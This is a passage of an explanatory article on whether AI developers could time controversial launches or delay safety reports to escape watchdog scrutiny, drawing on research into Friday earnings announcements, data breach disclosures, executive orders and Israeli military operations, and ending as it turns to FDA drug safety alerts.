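# The timing of controversial AI launches and the limits of public scrutiny

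## Why would the date of a launch matter to oversight?

Strategic timing is the practice of choosing the date of an action or announcement so that fewer people notice it or react to it. Governments are the most common suspects. On 14 June 2018, the day the football World Cup opened in Russia, the Russian government announced a higher retirement age and a higher value added tax. This and several similar coincidences led the economists Djourelova and Durante to ask, in a VoxEU column, whether politicians pick such days on purpose. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) can also choose their launch dates, and much of the scrutiny of their products comes from outsiders after release. If those outsiders are busy that week, they may examine the product less closely or not at all.

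A launch makes an AI model, product or feature available to users outside the developer. Internal use means running a model only inside the company, either before a launch or instead of one. Many developers publish a safety report with a launch, often called a system card or model card, that describes the model's tests and risks. Watchdogs are the journalists, campaign groups, researchers and other outsiders who examine launches and raise objections but have no power to stop a launch.

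### From launch to consequence

Suppose a developer launches a feature that imitates anyone's voice from a ten-second recording. For public scrutiny to work, somebody has to notice the feature and work out how fraudsters could use it. Reporters have to decide that the objection is worth covering. Campaign groups, legislators or regulators then have to take it up, and their response has to either have consequences for the developer, such as lost customers, a lawsuit or a new rule, or persuade it to change the feature. Some objections skip a step, as when a campaign group complains directly to a regulator, but most need every step.

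Small drops in the chance of each step compound. If each of the four steps has an 80% chance of happening once the step before it has happened, all four happen about 41% of the time. If everyone is somewhat busier and each chance falls to 67%, all four happen about 20% of the time.

In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Eisensee and Strömberg measured the press's part in such a chain for foreign disasters. They studied 5,212 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002, and recorded whether US television networks covered each one and whether the US government's Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent help. To measure how full the news was, they counted the minutes that each day's evening broadcasts gave to their top three stories. They called this news pressure, and the term now covers any daily measure of how far other big stories fill the news. News pressure was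 highest in 1995 on 3 October, when a jury found O.J. Simpson not guilty of murder and the top three stories took up sixteen and a half minutes.

Two storms in India show how competing news can affect a government's response. The first killed 250 people when there was little other news. The networks covered it, the US ambassador declared a disaster, and relief followed. About a year later, a similar storm killed 278 people on the day a student shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta. The networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the US government sent the storm's victims no relief.

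Over the whole sample, 2.4 extra minutes on the top three stories lowered a disaster's chance of coverage by 4 percentage points and its chance of relief by 3. Those are large drops, given that about 10% of disasters got coverage and about 20% got relief. Need can't explain the pattern, since a trial in Los Angeles doesn't change how many people a flood kills abroad. To test whether the big stories distracted officials directly, rather than by reducing press coverage of disasters, Eisensee and Strömberg dropped the observations with the highest third of news pressure in each year. The estimates held up or grew. A developer that wants a quiet launch would benefit whether big stories reduce press coverage or distract officials directly.

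Coverage also increases public interest. In *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?*, Durante and Zhuravskaya (2015) found that Google searches about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict rose by 12% with each additional story about it on US evening television. Because responses take time, the day after an action can matter as much as the day itself. Djourelova and Durante found that next-day stories about US presidents' executive orders were more likely to feature reactions from Congress.

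Airtime on evening television is a crude measure of who is paying attention to AI. A researcher who tests models may ignore a World Cup but still miss a launch because a rival developer released something bigger that morning.

### Fire alarms and police patrols

How much a launch's date matters depends on who is supposed to be watching. The standard vocabulary for oversight comes from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, by the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz (1984). The paper responded to a common complaint that the US Congress neglected its duty to oversee government agencies.

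In police-patrol oversight, the authority inspects on its own initiative by reading documents, commissioning studies, sending people into the field and holding hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, the authority acts when outsiders complain, and its own work is mostly to make complaints possible. According to Magazinnik in the MIT course *Introduction to the American Political Process*, Congress does this by giving citizens and interest groups access to information, standing to challenge decisions in court, and help in acting together.

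McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress had not neglected oversight but sensibly preferred alarms to patrols. Legislators want re-election, and patrols take up their time on agencies that no voter is angry about. Alarms require almost no effort from legislators, because interest groups do the watching, and they bring grievances that legislators can take credit for fixing. Alarms can also catch violations that patrols miss, because laws often state their goals so vaguely that an inspector can't tell whether an agency has broken the law until someone explains how it hurt them. An agency that expects a complaint may behave better in the first place, as Cameron and Gordon (2021) infer from the same argument in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*.

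In *A Congressional Oversight Office*, Kamarck (2016) complains that Congress follows headlines and has let routine monitoring lapse. She cites one count in which oversight hearings, excluding those of the appropriations committees, fell from 782 in the first half of 1983 to 287 in the first half of 1997. She objects that headlines prompt oversight after something has gone badly wrong, when routine monitoring might have found the problem earlier.

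According to Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, a legislator can learn what an agency is doing from direct monitoring, from the agency's own account, or from a knowledgeable third party. These sources have fairly close counterparts in an AI launch. Direct monitoring would include pre-deployment review, in which a government or an independent body examines a system before launch, with or without the power to block it. The developer's own account is the safety report, and the third party is the watchdog. Lupia and McCubbins see a serious drawback in each source: monitoring takes time and effort, the agency may withhold what it knows, and the third party may slant its account to serve its own interests.

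The analogy is weak in one respect. McCubbins and Schwartz assumed that agencies act on behalf of Congress, which can punish them. A private AI developer does not act for any legislature, so an official who hears the alarm may have no legal power to act on it.

Theorists since 1984 have mostly worried about whether the people raising alarms are honest. Bawn (1994) notes in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* that interest groups' reports are not necessarily credible, because the groups are parties to the dispute. Cameron and Gordon review models in which a biased complainant reports only the errors that hurt it, or raises so many false alarms that the authority stops listening. They themselves conclude that in elections, alarms work well only if voters can check them at almost no cost. According to the abstract of *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk*, signals from the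 media and interest groups can also be so coarse, compared with what an agency has to decide, that its decisions become biased and inconsistent.

Strategic timing exploits a more basic assumption, that the people who raise the alarm are paying attention. Alarms save the authority effort because other people do the watching. In the case that Bawn discusses, an organised interest group understands a proposal without effort, while an unorganised one has to work to find out what it would do. Most watchdogs have to test a new AI product to learn about it, which leaves them less time for other launches. The authority must be paying attention too, since Cameron and Gordon define a fire alarm as a notice that is "readily perceived". A developer can choose to launch in a week when watchdogs are too busy to test the product, or when the authority is too busy to notice an honest and accurate complaint.

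### When waiting pays

Suppose a developer is ready to launch a voice feature today. On an ordinary day like this, the launch has a 40% chance of causing a backlash that would cost the company $50 million, so the expected cost is $20 million. In two weeks, a national election will fill the news, and the chance of a backlash will be only 20%, which lowers the expected cost to $10 million. Waiting costs $3 million a week in lost sales, or $6 million in total, so the developer's expected gain from waiting is $4 million.

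In general, waiting pays when

(*p* − *q*) × *B* > *c* × *w*

where *p* is the chance of a backlash on an ordinary day, *q* the chance on a busy one, *B* the cost of a backlash, *c* the cost of a week's delay and *w* the number of weeks. Changing one number at a time shows how easily the answer flips.

| What changes | Expected saving | Cost of waiting | Does waiting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 6 | Yes |
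| A backlash would cost 20, not 50 | 4 | 6 | No |
| A week's delay costs 6, not 3 | 10 | 12 | No |
| The event has only an even chance of filling the news | 5 | 6 | No |

Strategic timing should show up for controversial launches, because a developer has little to gain from hiding a launch that nobody would mind. Timing probably stops helping when a launch is so alarming that every newsroom would cover it on any day. Eisensee and Strömberg found that coverage mattered most for moderately newsworthy disasters, which made the news only when little else was happening. For these, a news story raised the chance of relief by around 70 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. The average effect over all disasters was unlikely to exceed 16 points.

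If developers time launches at all, they are also probably more likely to do so with optional features in existing products than with flagship models, because delaying a feature does less harm to the developer. A two-week delay may do a lot of damage to a flagship model in a close race with rivals, but almost none to an optional feature.

Finally, launches should cluster around newsworthy events whose dates are known in advance, such as elections and sports finals, because developers can't schedule a launch for the day of an earthquake. A developer could hold a finished product until a surprise fills the news, but it should expect to lose more by waiting than it gains. If one week in ten brings a big enough surprise, each week of waiting loses 3 and gives a one-in-ten chance of saving 10, which is worth 1.

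Durante and Zhuravskaya reasoned similarly about military attacks. They argued that if an army times its attacks to avoid bad publicity, the pattern should appear for attacks that put civilians at risk, in periods when the army is free to postpone, and before events it could foresee. People can reason this way without a formal model. For example, an internal Meta memo on smart glasses plainly described a future time when likely critics would be busy with other concerns.

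The arithmetic leaves out two reasons not to time a launch for a busy news day. First, most launches are also advertisements, and a busy news day reduces attention to praise as well as criticism. A developer that wants millions of new users may care more about the praise. Second, the example counts a backlash avoided on launch day as avoided for good, although the product stays on the market and watchdogs can come back to it. If half of the avoided backlashes arrive a month later at full strength, the saving falls from 10 to 5 and waiting is no longer worthwhile.

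When a developer gains by timing a launch, the result can be a less safe product as well as less criticism. Suppose the company could spend 18 to make the voice feature harmless, which would remove any chance of a backlash. If it must launch on an ordinary day, it faces an expected cost of 20, so it spends the 18. If it can wait for the election, its total expected cost is 10 plus 6, or 16, so it leaves the feature as it is. The option to wait removes the company's incentive to make the safety improvement that the threat of an alarm would have produced.

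### Late disclosure and silence

Choosing a launch date to avoid scrutiny doesn't hide any information, because anyone can still examine the product and whatever the developer has published about it. Two other ways of avoiding scrutiny do withhold information. A developer can disclose late, for instance by publishing the safety report three weeks after the launch, when reporters have moved on. Or it can disclose nothing, by never publishing its test results or by using a powerful model internally without any outsider knowing.

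Late safety reports, silence and strategic timing are not equally easy to detect. Anyone can spot a late report by comparing its publication date with the launch date. Silence tends to come to light through a leak, a lawsuit or an inspection. Strategic timing is very hard to prove from a single launch, because almost every date is close to some large event. Proving it takes either a pattern across many launches or a document that records the motive.

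A developer can also swap one method of avoiding scrutiny for another. If publishing the safety report late would cut the chance of a backlash from 40% to 20% at a cost of 1, the company has no reason to spend 6 on waiting for an election. A shortage of well-timed launches would therefore be weak evidence that developers welcome scrutiny, since they may have cheaper ways to avoid it. Conversely, a law that required every safety report to appear on launch day would prevent late disclosure and make the choice of day more valuable to developers. A notice period would address the date more directly. It would require developers to tell an authority or the public about a planned launch a fixed time in advance, so watchdogs who hear of the plan could start work before the product is out.

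## Do companies release bad news when attention is scarce?

Company earnings are the best-studied case of strategic timing, because researchers can measure how bad the news is. US listed companies report their profits every quarter, and analysts publish forecasts beforehand. The earnings surprise is the reported profit per share minus the middle forecast, divided by the share price. If a company whose shares cost $50 earns $0.90 a share when analysts expected $1.00, its surprise is −0.2%. Product launches have no comparable measure, because people disagree about which ones are bad news.

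### Earnings on Fridays

Investors may pay less attention to their work just before a weekend. *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements* (DellaVigna and Pollet, 2008) tests whether this affects share prices by comparing 8,166 Friday announcements by US companies with 135,417 from other weekdays, made between January 1995 and June 2006. It measures how far the share prices of companies with the best and worst earnings surprises moved apart, first at the announcement and then over the following months. On Fridays the immediate response was 15% smaller and the delayed response 70% larger. Trading volume was also 8% lower, as would be expected if fewer people were paying attention.

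In their model, some investors notice the news at once and trade on it, which moves the price part of the way. The price moves the rest of the way when the other investors catch up. More investors are distracted on Fridays, so a Friday announcement makes the first move smaller and the second one larger, but the total stays the same.

The estimates fit this fairly well. On ordinary weekdays, about 60% of the total response came at once and 40% came later. Cutting the 60 by 15% and raising the 40 by 70% gives 51 and 68, so the larger late response more than made up for the smaller immediate one. In an earlier version of the paper, *Investor Inattention, Firm Reaction, and Friday Earnings Announcements* (2005), DellaVigna and Pollet found that the long-run totals were similar.

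If attention is only postponed, releasing bad news on a Friday helps a manager who cares about next week's share price but not one who cares about the long-run price. Companies did seem to save bad news for Fridays. According to the 2005 version, Friday earnings were 45% more likely to fall short of analysts' forecasts and 25% more likely to be negative, and share returns around the announcement were half a percentage point lower. The pattern remained when DellaVigna and Pollet compared each company with itself, so differences between companies don't fully explain it.

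Share prices are unusually likely to catch up with neglected news because anyone who spots it can make money from it. DellaVigna and Pollet estimated that a portfolio built to exploit the Friday delay would have earned about 4 percentage points a month more than its risk explained. Watchdogs get no such reward for going back to an AI product released during an election, so attention to AI launches probably recovers fully only in the best case.

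### Are Friday companies different?

The response to Friday announcements could be weaker because of which companies announce then, rather than because investors are distracted. Suppose that a surprise of a given size always moves the shares of obscure companies by 2% and those of closely watched companies by 4%. Each group makes 100 announcements. The obscure companies make half of theirs on Fridays, and the watched companies make none. The average response is then 2% on Fridays and about 3.3% on other days. The Friday response is 40% weaker, even though the day has no effect on how investors respond to either group.

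Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016), in *Are Friday announcements special?*, tested for this kind of selection bias in announcements of earnings, mergers, dividend changes, share repurchases and sales of new shares by listed companies. All five drew weaker responses on Fridays, which on its face was more evidence of inattention.

In the first of two steps, they compared Monday-to-Thursday announcements from companies that had made at least one Friday announcement with those from companies that had made none. If Fridays distract investors, investors should respond equally to both groups on those days. In a post about the paper, Vedrashko likens this to giving every subject a placebo. Investors responded more weakly to the Friday companies on each of those days, for all five types of announcement, so something about these companies was dampening the response.

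In the second step, the researchers dropped the companies that never announced on Fridays and compared the remaining companies' Friday announcements with their announcements on other days. The difference disappeared. The method doesn't require knowing what makes the Friday companies unusual, which is useful because researchers can only adjust for characteristics they have data on.

In related work presented at a Tinbergen Institute (2013) seminar, Michaely and his co-authors found that the weak response to Friday announcements came entirely from those made after trading hours. It disappeared when they matched those companies with others of similar size, ownership and analyst coverage, and when they compared the same companies' announcements on different evenings. They concluded that the lower trading volume on Fridays was also unrelated to earnings.

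The objection is strong, but it hasn't settled the question. DellaVigna and Pollet argued in 2005 that differences between companies would be unlikely to produce both a weaker immediate response and a stronger delayed one. In *Are Friday Announcements Special in a Continuous Disclosure Environment?*, Chapple, Duong and Truong (2021) re-ran the US comparison and found that correcting for selection removed the Friday effect for every type of announcement except earnings, the type DellaVigna and Pollet had studied.

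Chapple and her co-authors studied Australia, where continuous disclosure rules leave companies little room to hold important news until a Friday. They found no sign that investors there neglect Friday announcements. If weekends distracted investors, they should do so in Australia too, so this counts against that explanation. It fits the idea that the US pattern depends on which companies choose to announce on Fridays.

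*The Preholiday Corporate Announcement Effect* (Autore and Jiang, 2014) found that investors reacted less to bad news released just before or on a holiday, though this effect later reversed. The result survived a correction for selection bias. However, investors reacted more strongly to good news on the same days. Distracted investors should react less to both, so good mood seems to explain the holiday pattern better than inattention does. Under either explanation, a company would benefit from releasing bad news around a holiday.

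Friday evenings may also be a special case. In a second 2016 paper, *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news*, Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko found that companies announce their worst earnings news then. Company insiders afterwards traded in the direction of the news, and the delayed movement in share prices was larger than for announcements at any other time of the week. Companies that announced on Friday evenings were also less likely to hold a conference call, where analysts could ask questions, and more likely to go through a major restructuring afterwards. The researchers concluded that only Friday evening announcements showed rational opportunism by managers.

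The large delayed movement is hard to reconcile with their other paper, in which investors paid as much attention on Fridays as on any other day. Perhaps these companies' share prices respond slowly no matter when they announce, or perhaps skipping the conference call hides more than the choice of date does. The tactic is rare in any case, since only about 1% of US earnings announcements come out on a Friday outside trading hours (Brandner, Theissen and Palan, 2023, *Earnings Announcement Timing in Selected Equity Markets*).

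### Evenings, busy days and short notice

Share prices are an indirect measure of attention, since they also depend on the kind of company announcing and who trades its shares. In *Market (In)Attention and the Strategic Scheduling and Timing of Earnings Announcements*, deHaan, Shevlin and Thornock (2015) measured attention more directly, by counting news articles and checking how quickly analysts updated their forecasts for about 120,000 US announcements between 2000 and 2011. For shorter periods, they also had data on downloads of company filings from the regulator's website and Google searches for the company's ticker symbol. A busy day here is one on which many companies report earnings.

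| Measure of attention | After trading hours | Busiest days, against slowest | Fridays |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles about the earnings | 7% fewer | 12% fewer | No clear difference |
| Speed of analysts' updates | 7% slower | 4% slower | No clear difference |
| Downloads of company filings | 19% fewer | 30% fewer | More |
| Google searches | No clear difference | 2% fewer | No clear difference |

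Like Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko, deHaan and colleagues concluded that Fridays don't distract people, though they reached that conclusion in a different way. They did find that people were distracted in the evenings and on busy days.

Companies released worse news when attention was likely to be scarce. The average earnings surprise in the sample was −0.1% of the share price. Surprises were worse by 70% of that average after trading hours, by 190% on Fridays, and by 100% on the busiest days compared with the slowest. For a $50 share, the Friday difference is about ten cents of quarterly profit per share. Companies also moved good news to times when they could expect more attention.

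Companies can use timing to hide bad news only if a change of date doesn't look suspicious. deHaan and colleagues found that 82% of companies changed the weekday of their announcement at least once within a year, mostly, they thought, for mundane reasons such as scheduling conflicts. A manager who moves bad news to a time when fewer people are paying attention can therefore go unnoticed. Managers can also tell in advance which days will be busy, because the earnings season follows nearly the same calendar each year. AI developers don't have such a regular schedule, but they can change a launch date without explanation if they haven't announced it.

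Companies can also give less warning. deHaan and colleagues had data on how far ahead companies told investors the date of about 55,000 announcements. The average notice was just under 16 days, and about a quarter of companies gave a week or less. Companies with worse news gave shorter notice. When notice was shorter, analysts responded more slowly and there were fewer downloads, but there was no clear difference in the number of articles or searches. This is probably because analysts plan their work around the calendar, while a reporter can write a short story on the day.

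Investors seem to have learned to read a Friday earnings date as a sign of bad news. A company's share price fell by about 0.28% relative to the market as soon as it scheduled its earnings announcement for a Friday, before the results were public. There was no such immediate fall when a company chose an evening or a busy day. Trying to hide bad news on a Friday may therefore be self-defeating.

A company may also release complicated news in the evening for a more innocent reason, to give investors a night to read it before trading starts. Cuñat and Groen-Xu (2023), in *Timing Complex News to Target Attention*, found a way to separate this motive from the wish to hide bad news. A US company has four business days to report an important event, such as the departure of its chief executive. If the regulator's system accepts the report before 5:30 pm, the public can see it almost at once. A later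 report appears at 6 the next morning, along with about 270 others, three and a half hours before the market opens.

Cuñat and Groen-Xu found that reports filed just before the cutoff were about 1,000 words longer than those filed just after it, covered more topics and were harder to read. A company trying to bury complicated news would do the opposite and file just after the cutoff, at 5:35 for example. The reports filed before the cutoff also got 19 more downloads in their first day of visibility. Share prices settled faster after these reports, as one would expect if investors had used the extra time.

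This doesn't contradict deHaan and colleagues, because complicated news isn't the same as bad news, but it does show that an evening release can be an attempt to get attention. Cuñat and Groen-Xu note that the motives of seeking attention and avoiding it can coexist, since a company with a reputation for openness finds it easier to hide something. The AI equivalent of releasing complicated news in the evening would be publishing a long safety report when testers have time to read it.

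### Data breaches

Losing customers' passwords is more embarrassing for a company than missing an earnings forecast by a few cents. The company must usually disclose the breach by law, but it has some choice about the day. *Companies report data leaks on heavy news days* (Technical University of Munich, 2022) reports that deadlines in US states range from 30 to 90 days. Breach disclosures resemble AI launches more than quarterly earnings do, because they have no regular date and the public has a stake in the news.

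*Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions* (Foerderer and Schuetz, 2022) studied more than 8,000 breaches that listed US companies announced between 2008 and 2018. It measured news pressure using the *Wall Street Journal*, where investors would look, rather than evening television.

A wave of hacking could both fill the newspapers and force companies to announce breaches, so finding more announcements on busy news days would be weak evidence that companies time them. Foerderer and Schuetz therefore used only the part of news pressure that companies could foresee and plan around. They predicted how busy the news would be from the days on which many companies present quarterly results, which are known in advance, and checked whether breach announcements clustered on days with high predicted pressure. This predictor, which economists call an instrument, is useful only if it affects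 breach announcements through the news alone.

Companies announced 4.44% more data breaches when predictable news pressure was one standard deviation higher, as on a clearly busy but not extreme news day. The effect was stronger for severe breaches, for breaches the company had caused itself, and for leaks of healthcare data or login details. The stronger effect for self-caused breaches suggests that companies were timing announcements to avoid blame. Companies also review what they have to disclose during earnings season, so breaches might come out then for administrative reasons, but that routine shouldn't produce a larger effect when the company is at fault.

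Foerderer and Schuetz also estimated that, with average news pressure, companies lost a median of $347 million in market value after announcing a breach. With news pressure one standard deviation higher, the median loss was $85 million, about three quarters less.

These two results are hard to reconcile. If a busy day saves a typical company more than $250 million, companies should move far more than 4% of their announcements. They may often be unable to choose the day because a hacker, customer or reporter is about to reveal the breach, and many may never have thought of timing the announcement. The saving may also be smaller than it looks, because companies that announce on busy days might be ones whose shares barely respond to breaches on any day, as with the Friday companies. But companies also time announcements of severe breaches for busy days, which should increase losses on those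 days and make the saving look smaller than it is. Comparing breaches at the same company on busy and quiet days would help to settle this. Even a real initial saving may shrink if the price catches up later, as DellaVigna and Pollet estimate it does after Friday earnings announcements.

A company that waits for a busy day to disclose a breach harms investors and also leaves the people whose details have leaked exposed for longer. Schuetz adds that burying breaches lets both the companies that do it and other companies escape public pressure to improve their security. He and Foerderer recommend giving companies as little choice as possible over the date. European Union rules already require companies to report risky breaches within 72 hours, which leaves much less time to wait for a distraction.

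Companies can also soften a breach announcement by releasing good news alongside it. According to *Strategic news bundling and privacy breach disclosures*, which covers 2007 to 2014, companies that disclosed a breach tended to release more good news than usual on the same day. Each additional positive report could raise the share return by 0.47%, enough to offset the small fall from the breach. An AI developer could similarly announce a controversial feature alongside a popular one, without waiting for an election to distract the public.

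Facebook, now Meta, is a well-known suspected case. In March 2019 it disclosed that it had stored many users' passwords in readable form. Its post, *Keeping Passwords Secure* (Canahuati, 2019), put the number of affected Instagram users in the tens of thousands. On 18 April Facebook raised that number to millions by adding a few sentences to the middle of the post. The US government released the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 election the same day, and Quartz's *Millions of Instagram users had their passwords exposed* (2019) noted that almost every reporter was reading it. A Facebook spokesperson told HuffPost that the issue had already been widely reported and that the company had simply learned of more passwords stored this way.

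The date alone proves little, since Facebook may have finished its count that week. Editing a month-old post is more suspicious, because it attracts less notice than a new announcement, whatever the date. If Facebook meant to hide the news, it failed, at least with the press. PetaPixel's *Facebook Stored Millions of Instagram Passwords in Plaintext* (2019) collected scornful reactions from journalists who had spotted the update the same day and made its timing part of the story. Cases that nobody spotted would not appear in such a collection, so famous examples are a poor guide to how often the tactic works.

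### How far the evidence goes

There is good evidence that US companies time bad news. The pattern appears in both earnings announcements and data breach disclosures, which follow different rules, and in both cases it appears on busy days that companies could foresee. Some managers also admit to it. deHaan and colleagues cite a 1994 survey in which more than a third of respondents said they would change an earnings date depending on the news. But in a 2005 survey they also cite, 53% of executives said they released good and bad news equally fast.

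Part of the pattern may be unintentional, because a bad quarter may take longer to add up and check, which could push the results to the evening or the end of the week. deHaan and colleagues tried to account for this by controlling for how many days each company took to report. The explanation also fits breaches poorly, because the companies at fault were the ones that sought out busy days.

The evidence is much weaker outside the United States. Brandner and colleagues examined 12,842 announcements by large companies in France, Germany, Japan and the UK between 2001 and 2021, and found no sign that companies saved bad news for particular weekdays. They could test the time of day only in Japan, where they also found no sign of strategic timing. They concluded that further regulation of announcement dates is probably unnecessary.

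That conclusion seems too strong for the three European countries, where the sample included only 75 to 144 Friday announcements per country. A moderate effect could easily go undetected in so few. The Japanese result, with 1,942 Friday announcements, is more convincing. Friday is also the most popular day for earnings in Japan, so a company that chose it would compete with many others for attention but wouldn't look as if it had something to hide.

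The claim about Fridays is the most disputed, and it mixes up two questions, whether companies release bad news on Fridays and whether investors then overlook it. Brandner and colleagues list deHaan and colleagues among the studies in which the Friday effect disappears, but only the inattention disappeared in that study, and the news was still much worse on Fridays. deHaan and colleagues suggest that managers either have another reason for choosing Fridays or are wrong about when people pay attention.

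If managers can misjudge when attention is scarce, evidence that companies time their announcements doesn't show that the timing works. An AI developer might delay a launch until a big sports final because its executives believe that critics will be watching the final, when the people who test models don't care about sport. Even if the launch received the usual scrutiny, the attempt would still be evidence of how the developer regards scrutiny.

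It is clearer that companies try to time bad news than that the timing fools investors. The best evidence that it does is that people read and write less about news released in the evening or on busy days, and that losses after breaches are smaller on busy days. Even in these cases, much of the response may only be delayed.

A company that launches a product on a busy news day can lose good publicity, which isn't a risk when it discloses a missed forecast or a leaked password. Song, Kushwaha and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Breaking News Break Investors' Attention?* that a company's share price rises less after it announces a new product when there is unrelated breaking news.

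## Do governments do the same?

Governments have left written evidence of strategic timing. On 11 September 2001, within an hour of the second plane hitting the World Trade Center, Jo Moore, an adviser to the British transport secretary, emailed colleagues that it was "a very good day" to release any news the department wanted to bury. Moore received a reprimand and an official warning but kept her job. The Independent reported that the prime minister, Tony Blair, endorsed that decision.

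Blair's government already planned its announcements around other news. It kept a weekly diary of upcoming political, cultural and sporting events, known as the Grid, according to *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics* (Djourelova and Durante, 2019). Moore's email was an attempt to change the Grid at short notice.

Nobody in the ministry could have foreseen the attacks, but a large ministry probably has some unwelcome news ready on any given day and can release it when a surprise event fills the news. A company with only one product to launch would usually lose more than it gained by waiting for such an event.

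One email can't show how common the practice is. To find out, researchers have to check many decisions for the pattern that strategic timing should produce. That pattern should appear mainly for controversial actions, for actions that are easy to postpone, and around events that officials can foresee.

### Military operations

Durante and Zhuravskaya used daily records of Israeli operations in the West Bank and Gaza, and of Palestinian attacks on Israel, from 2000 to 2011. They measured news pressure on three US television networks, leaving out stories about Israel or the Palestinians. Deadly Israeli attacks were more likely, and killed more people, when news pressure was high the next day.

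Palestinian attacks showed no such pattern. Durante and Zhuravskaya had not expected a clear one, because publicity may turn opinion abroad against armed groups but can also bring them recruits at home. The attacks also came from several independent factions, which would have struggled to coordinate their dates.

The link between Israeli attacks and busy news could have an innocent explanation. A crisis elsewhere in the Middle East might both fill the American news and prompt an Israeli operation. Much big news is also impossible to foresee, so no army could plan around it. To deal with both problems, Durante and Zhuravskaya searched US political and sports calendars for events unrelated to foreign policy, and kept only those that dominated the news. American officials set the date of a primary election, for example, long in advance and for reasons unrelated to Israeli military plans.

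Zhuravskaya (2017), in *Independent Media and Contemporary Military Doctrines*, reports that Israel carried out attacks on 53.2% of the days before such events, compared with 38.7% of other days. The number of victims per day was about one and a half times as high. These percentages are unadjusted, and violence changed greatly over the period, so part of the gap could reflect which years the events fell in. However, the link with news pressure remained after adjusting for the year, the season, the day of the week and recent Palestinian attacks.

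In an earlier version of the paper, Durante and Zhuravskaya read the headlines on days with very high news pressure to test whether the news was foreseeable. Natural or man-made disasters accounted for 46% of the headlines when no Israeli operation had taken place the day before, but only 12% when one had. The operations tended to come before big news that planners could have expected.

The pattern also depended on whether the army could wait. During the Second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that lasted until February 2005, deadly attacks took place on two days out of three, and the army often had to retaliate quickly. The pattern appears only in the calmer years that followed. It is also absent for targeted killings, which the Israeli army treats as extremely urgent.

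Finally, the pattern appeared only for operations likely to kill civilians, such as those that used artillery or missiles or took place in densely populated areas. About 68% of operations that used heavy weapons killed someone, compared with 34% of all Israeli operations.

News on the following day mattered most, even though US networks ran twice as many stories about the conflict on the day of an attack as on the day after. An army that simply wanted fewer stories would have looked for busy news on the same day. Durante and Zhuravskaya looked for the reason in hundreds of NBC and CNN broadcasts. Reports on both days were equally likely to give the number of victims, but next-day reports were much more likely to tell the victims' life stories, interview their relatives and show their funerals. This is because reporters need time to reach the site of an attack, and by local custom families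 bury their dead the day after. Viewers tend to react more strongly to a grieving family than to a number, so next-day reports probably do more damage to Israel's image.

There is some direct evidence that Israeli commanders considered cameras when planning operations. Zhuravskaya quotes Major General Moshe Ya'alon, soon to become the army's chief of staff, as saying in 2002 that the army scheduled helicopter operations after dark to make them harder to photograph. This doesn't show that anyone timed operations around American elections. Elections and inaugurations also occupy the US government, whose reaction may have worried Israel more than news coverage did. The difference between same-day and next-day reports suggests that the press was the main concern, but the calendar test can't separate worry about the press from worry about the US government.

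### Executive orders

An executive order is an instruction from the US president that has the force of law without a vote in Congress. The president can sign one on almost any day, which makes orders well suited to a study of timing. Djourelova and Durante examined orders signed between 1979 and 2016. A controversial order can fill the news, so they left out stories about an order or its subject when they measured news pressure. They dropped, for instance, a report about stem cells that never mentioned President Obama's 2009 order on stem cell research.

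Presidents signed at least one order on about 10% of days. When news pressure on the following day was five minutes higher, the chance of a signing rose by 2.3 percentage points. This increase occurred only under divided government, when the party opposing the president controlled at least one chamber of Congress.

Five minutes is a large increase, since the top three stories took up about eight minutes on average. A more typical increase of two and a half minutes (one standard deviation) raises the chance of a signing by about 1.1 percentage points. Presidents therefore seem to sign most orders without regard to the news and to reschedule a minority of them around it.

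Presidents moved the orders that could cause trouble. Djourelova and Durante compared orders on topics where Congress had recently voted against the president's position with orders on less disputed topics. They also checked which orders the Associated Press, a news agency that covers almost everything newsworthy, had reported on the day they were signed.

| Type of order, under divided government | Share of days with such an order | Change for five more minutes of next-day news pressure |
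|---|---|---|
| Disputed topic | 3.4% | +1.5 points |
| Less disputed topic | 3.0% | No clear change |
| Reported by the Associated Press | 5.7% | +1.6 points |
| Not reported by the Associated Press | 3.5% | No clear change |

Presidents had a reason to avoid publicity under divided government. When television covered an executive order in those periods, disapproval of the president was about 0.7 percentage points higher, but there was no such difference under unified government. Busy news reduced this publicity. Five more minutes of news pressure cut the airtime for stories about orders by around 75%. As with the Israeli operations, next-day coverage was more harmful than same-day coverage. It was more critical in tone and less likely to show the signing ceremony or a White House statement.

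Presidents can't easily postpone orders that deal with emergencies, and these orders showed no sign of timing. But only about 5% of orders were of this kind, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected.

To test whether presidents used foreseeable news, Djourelova and Durante sorted television stories by vocabulary. They treated words such as "inauguration" as signs of an expected event and words such as "earthquake" as signs of a surprise. Signings became more likely before days full of expected news but not before days full of surprises. This method is crude, but the two results were far apart.

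They also ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there shouldn't be one. A president can't know that an earthquake, a terrorist attack or a mass shooting will happen tomorrow, so signings shouldn't be more common the day before one, and they weren't. This result adds little, though, because the test was too weak to detect a problem. Such events lengthened the top three stories by only about 45 seconds. At the rate found for news pressure in general, that would change the chance of a signing by about 0.3 points, and the margin of error was more than ten times as large. The evidence that presidents anticipate the news comes mainly from the vocabulary test.

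Presidents can also create a distraction themselves, for example by scheduling a speech for the day after a signing. Djourelova and Durante found that signings were correlated with expected news whether or not it mentioned the president, so presidents may both create distractions and take advantage of other news.

The results for presidents and for the Israeli army support each other less than two unrelated studies would, because Durante worked on both studies, which use the same measure of news pressure and largely the same television archive.

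### Drug safety alerts

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) learns of a new side effect, it can issue a safety alert to doctors and patients. From 1999 to 2016 it issued more alerts on Fridays than on any other weekday. In *The Friday Effect*, Diestre, Barber and Santaló (2020) asked whether alerts were less effective because they were issued on a Friday. According to *Are Friday Drug Safety Alerts Deadly?* (2022), they examined 441 alerts and used reports to the FDA's database to see whether side effects fell afterwards.

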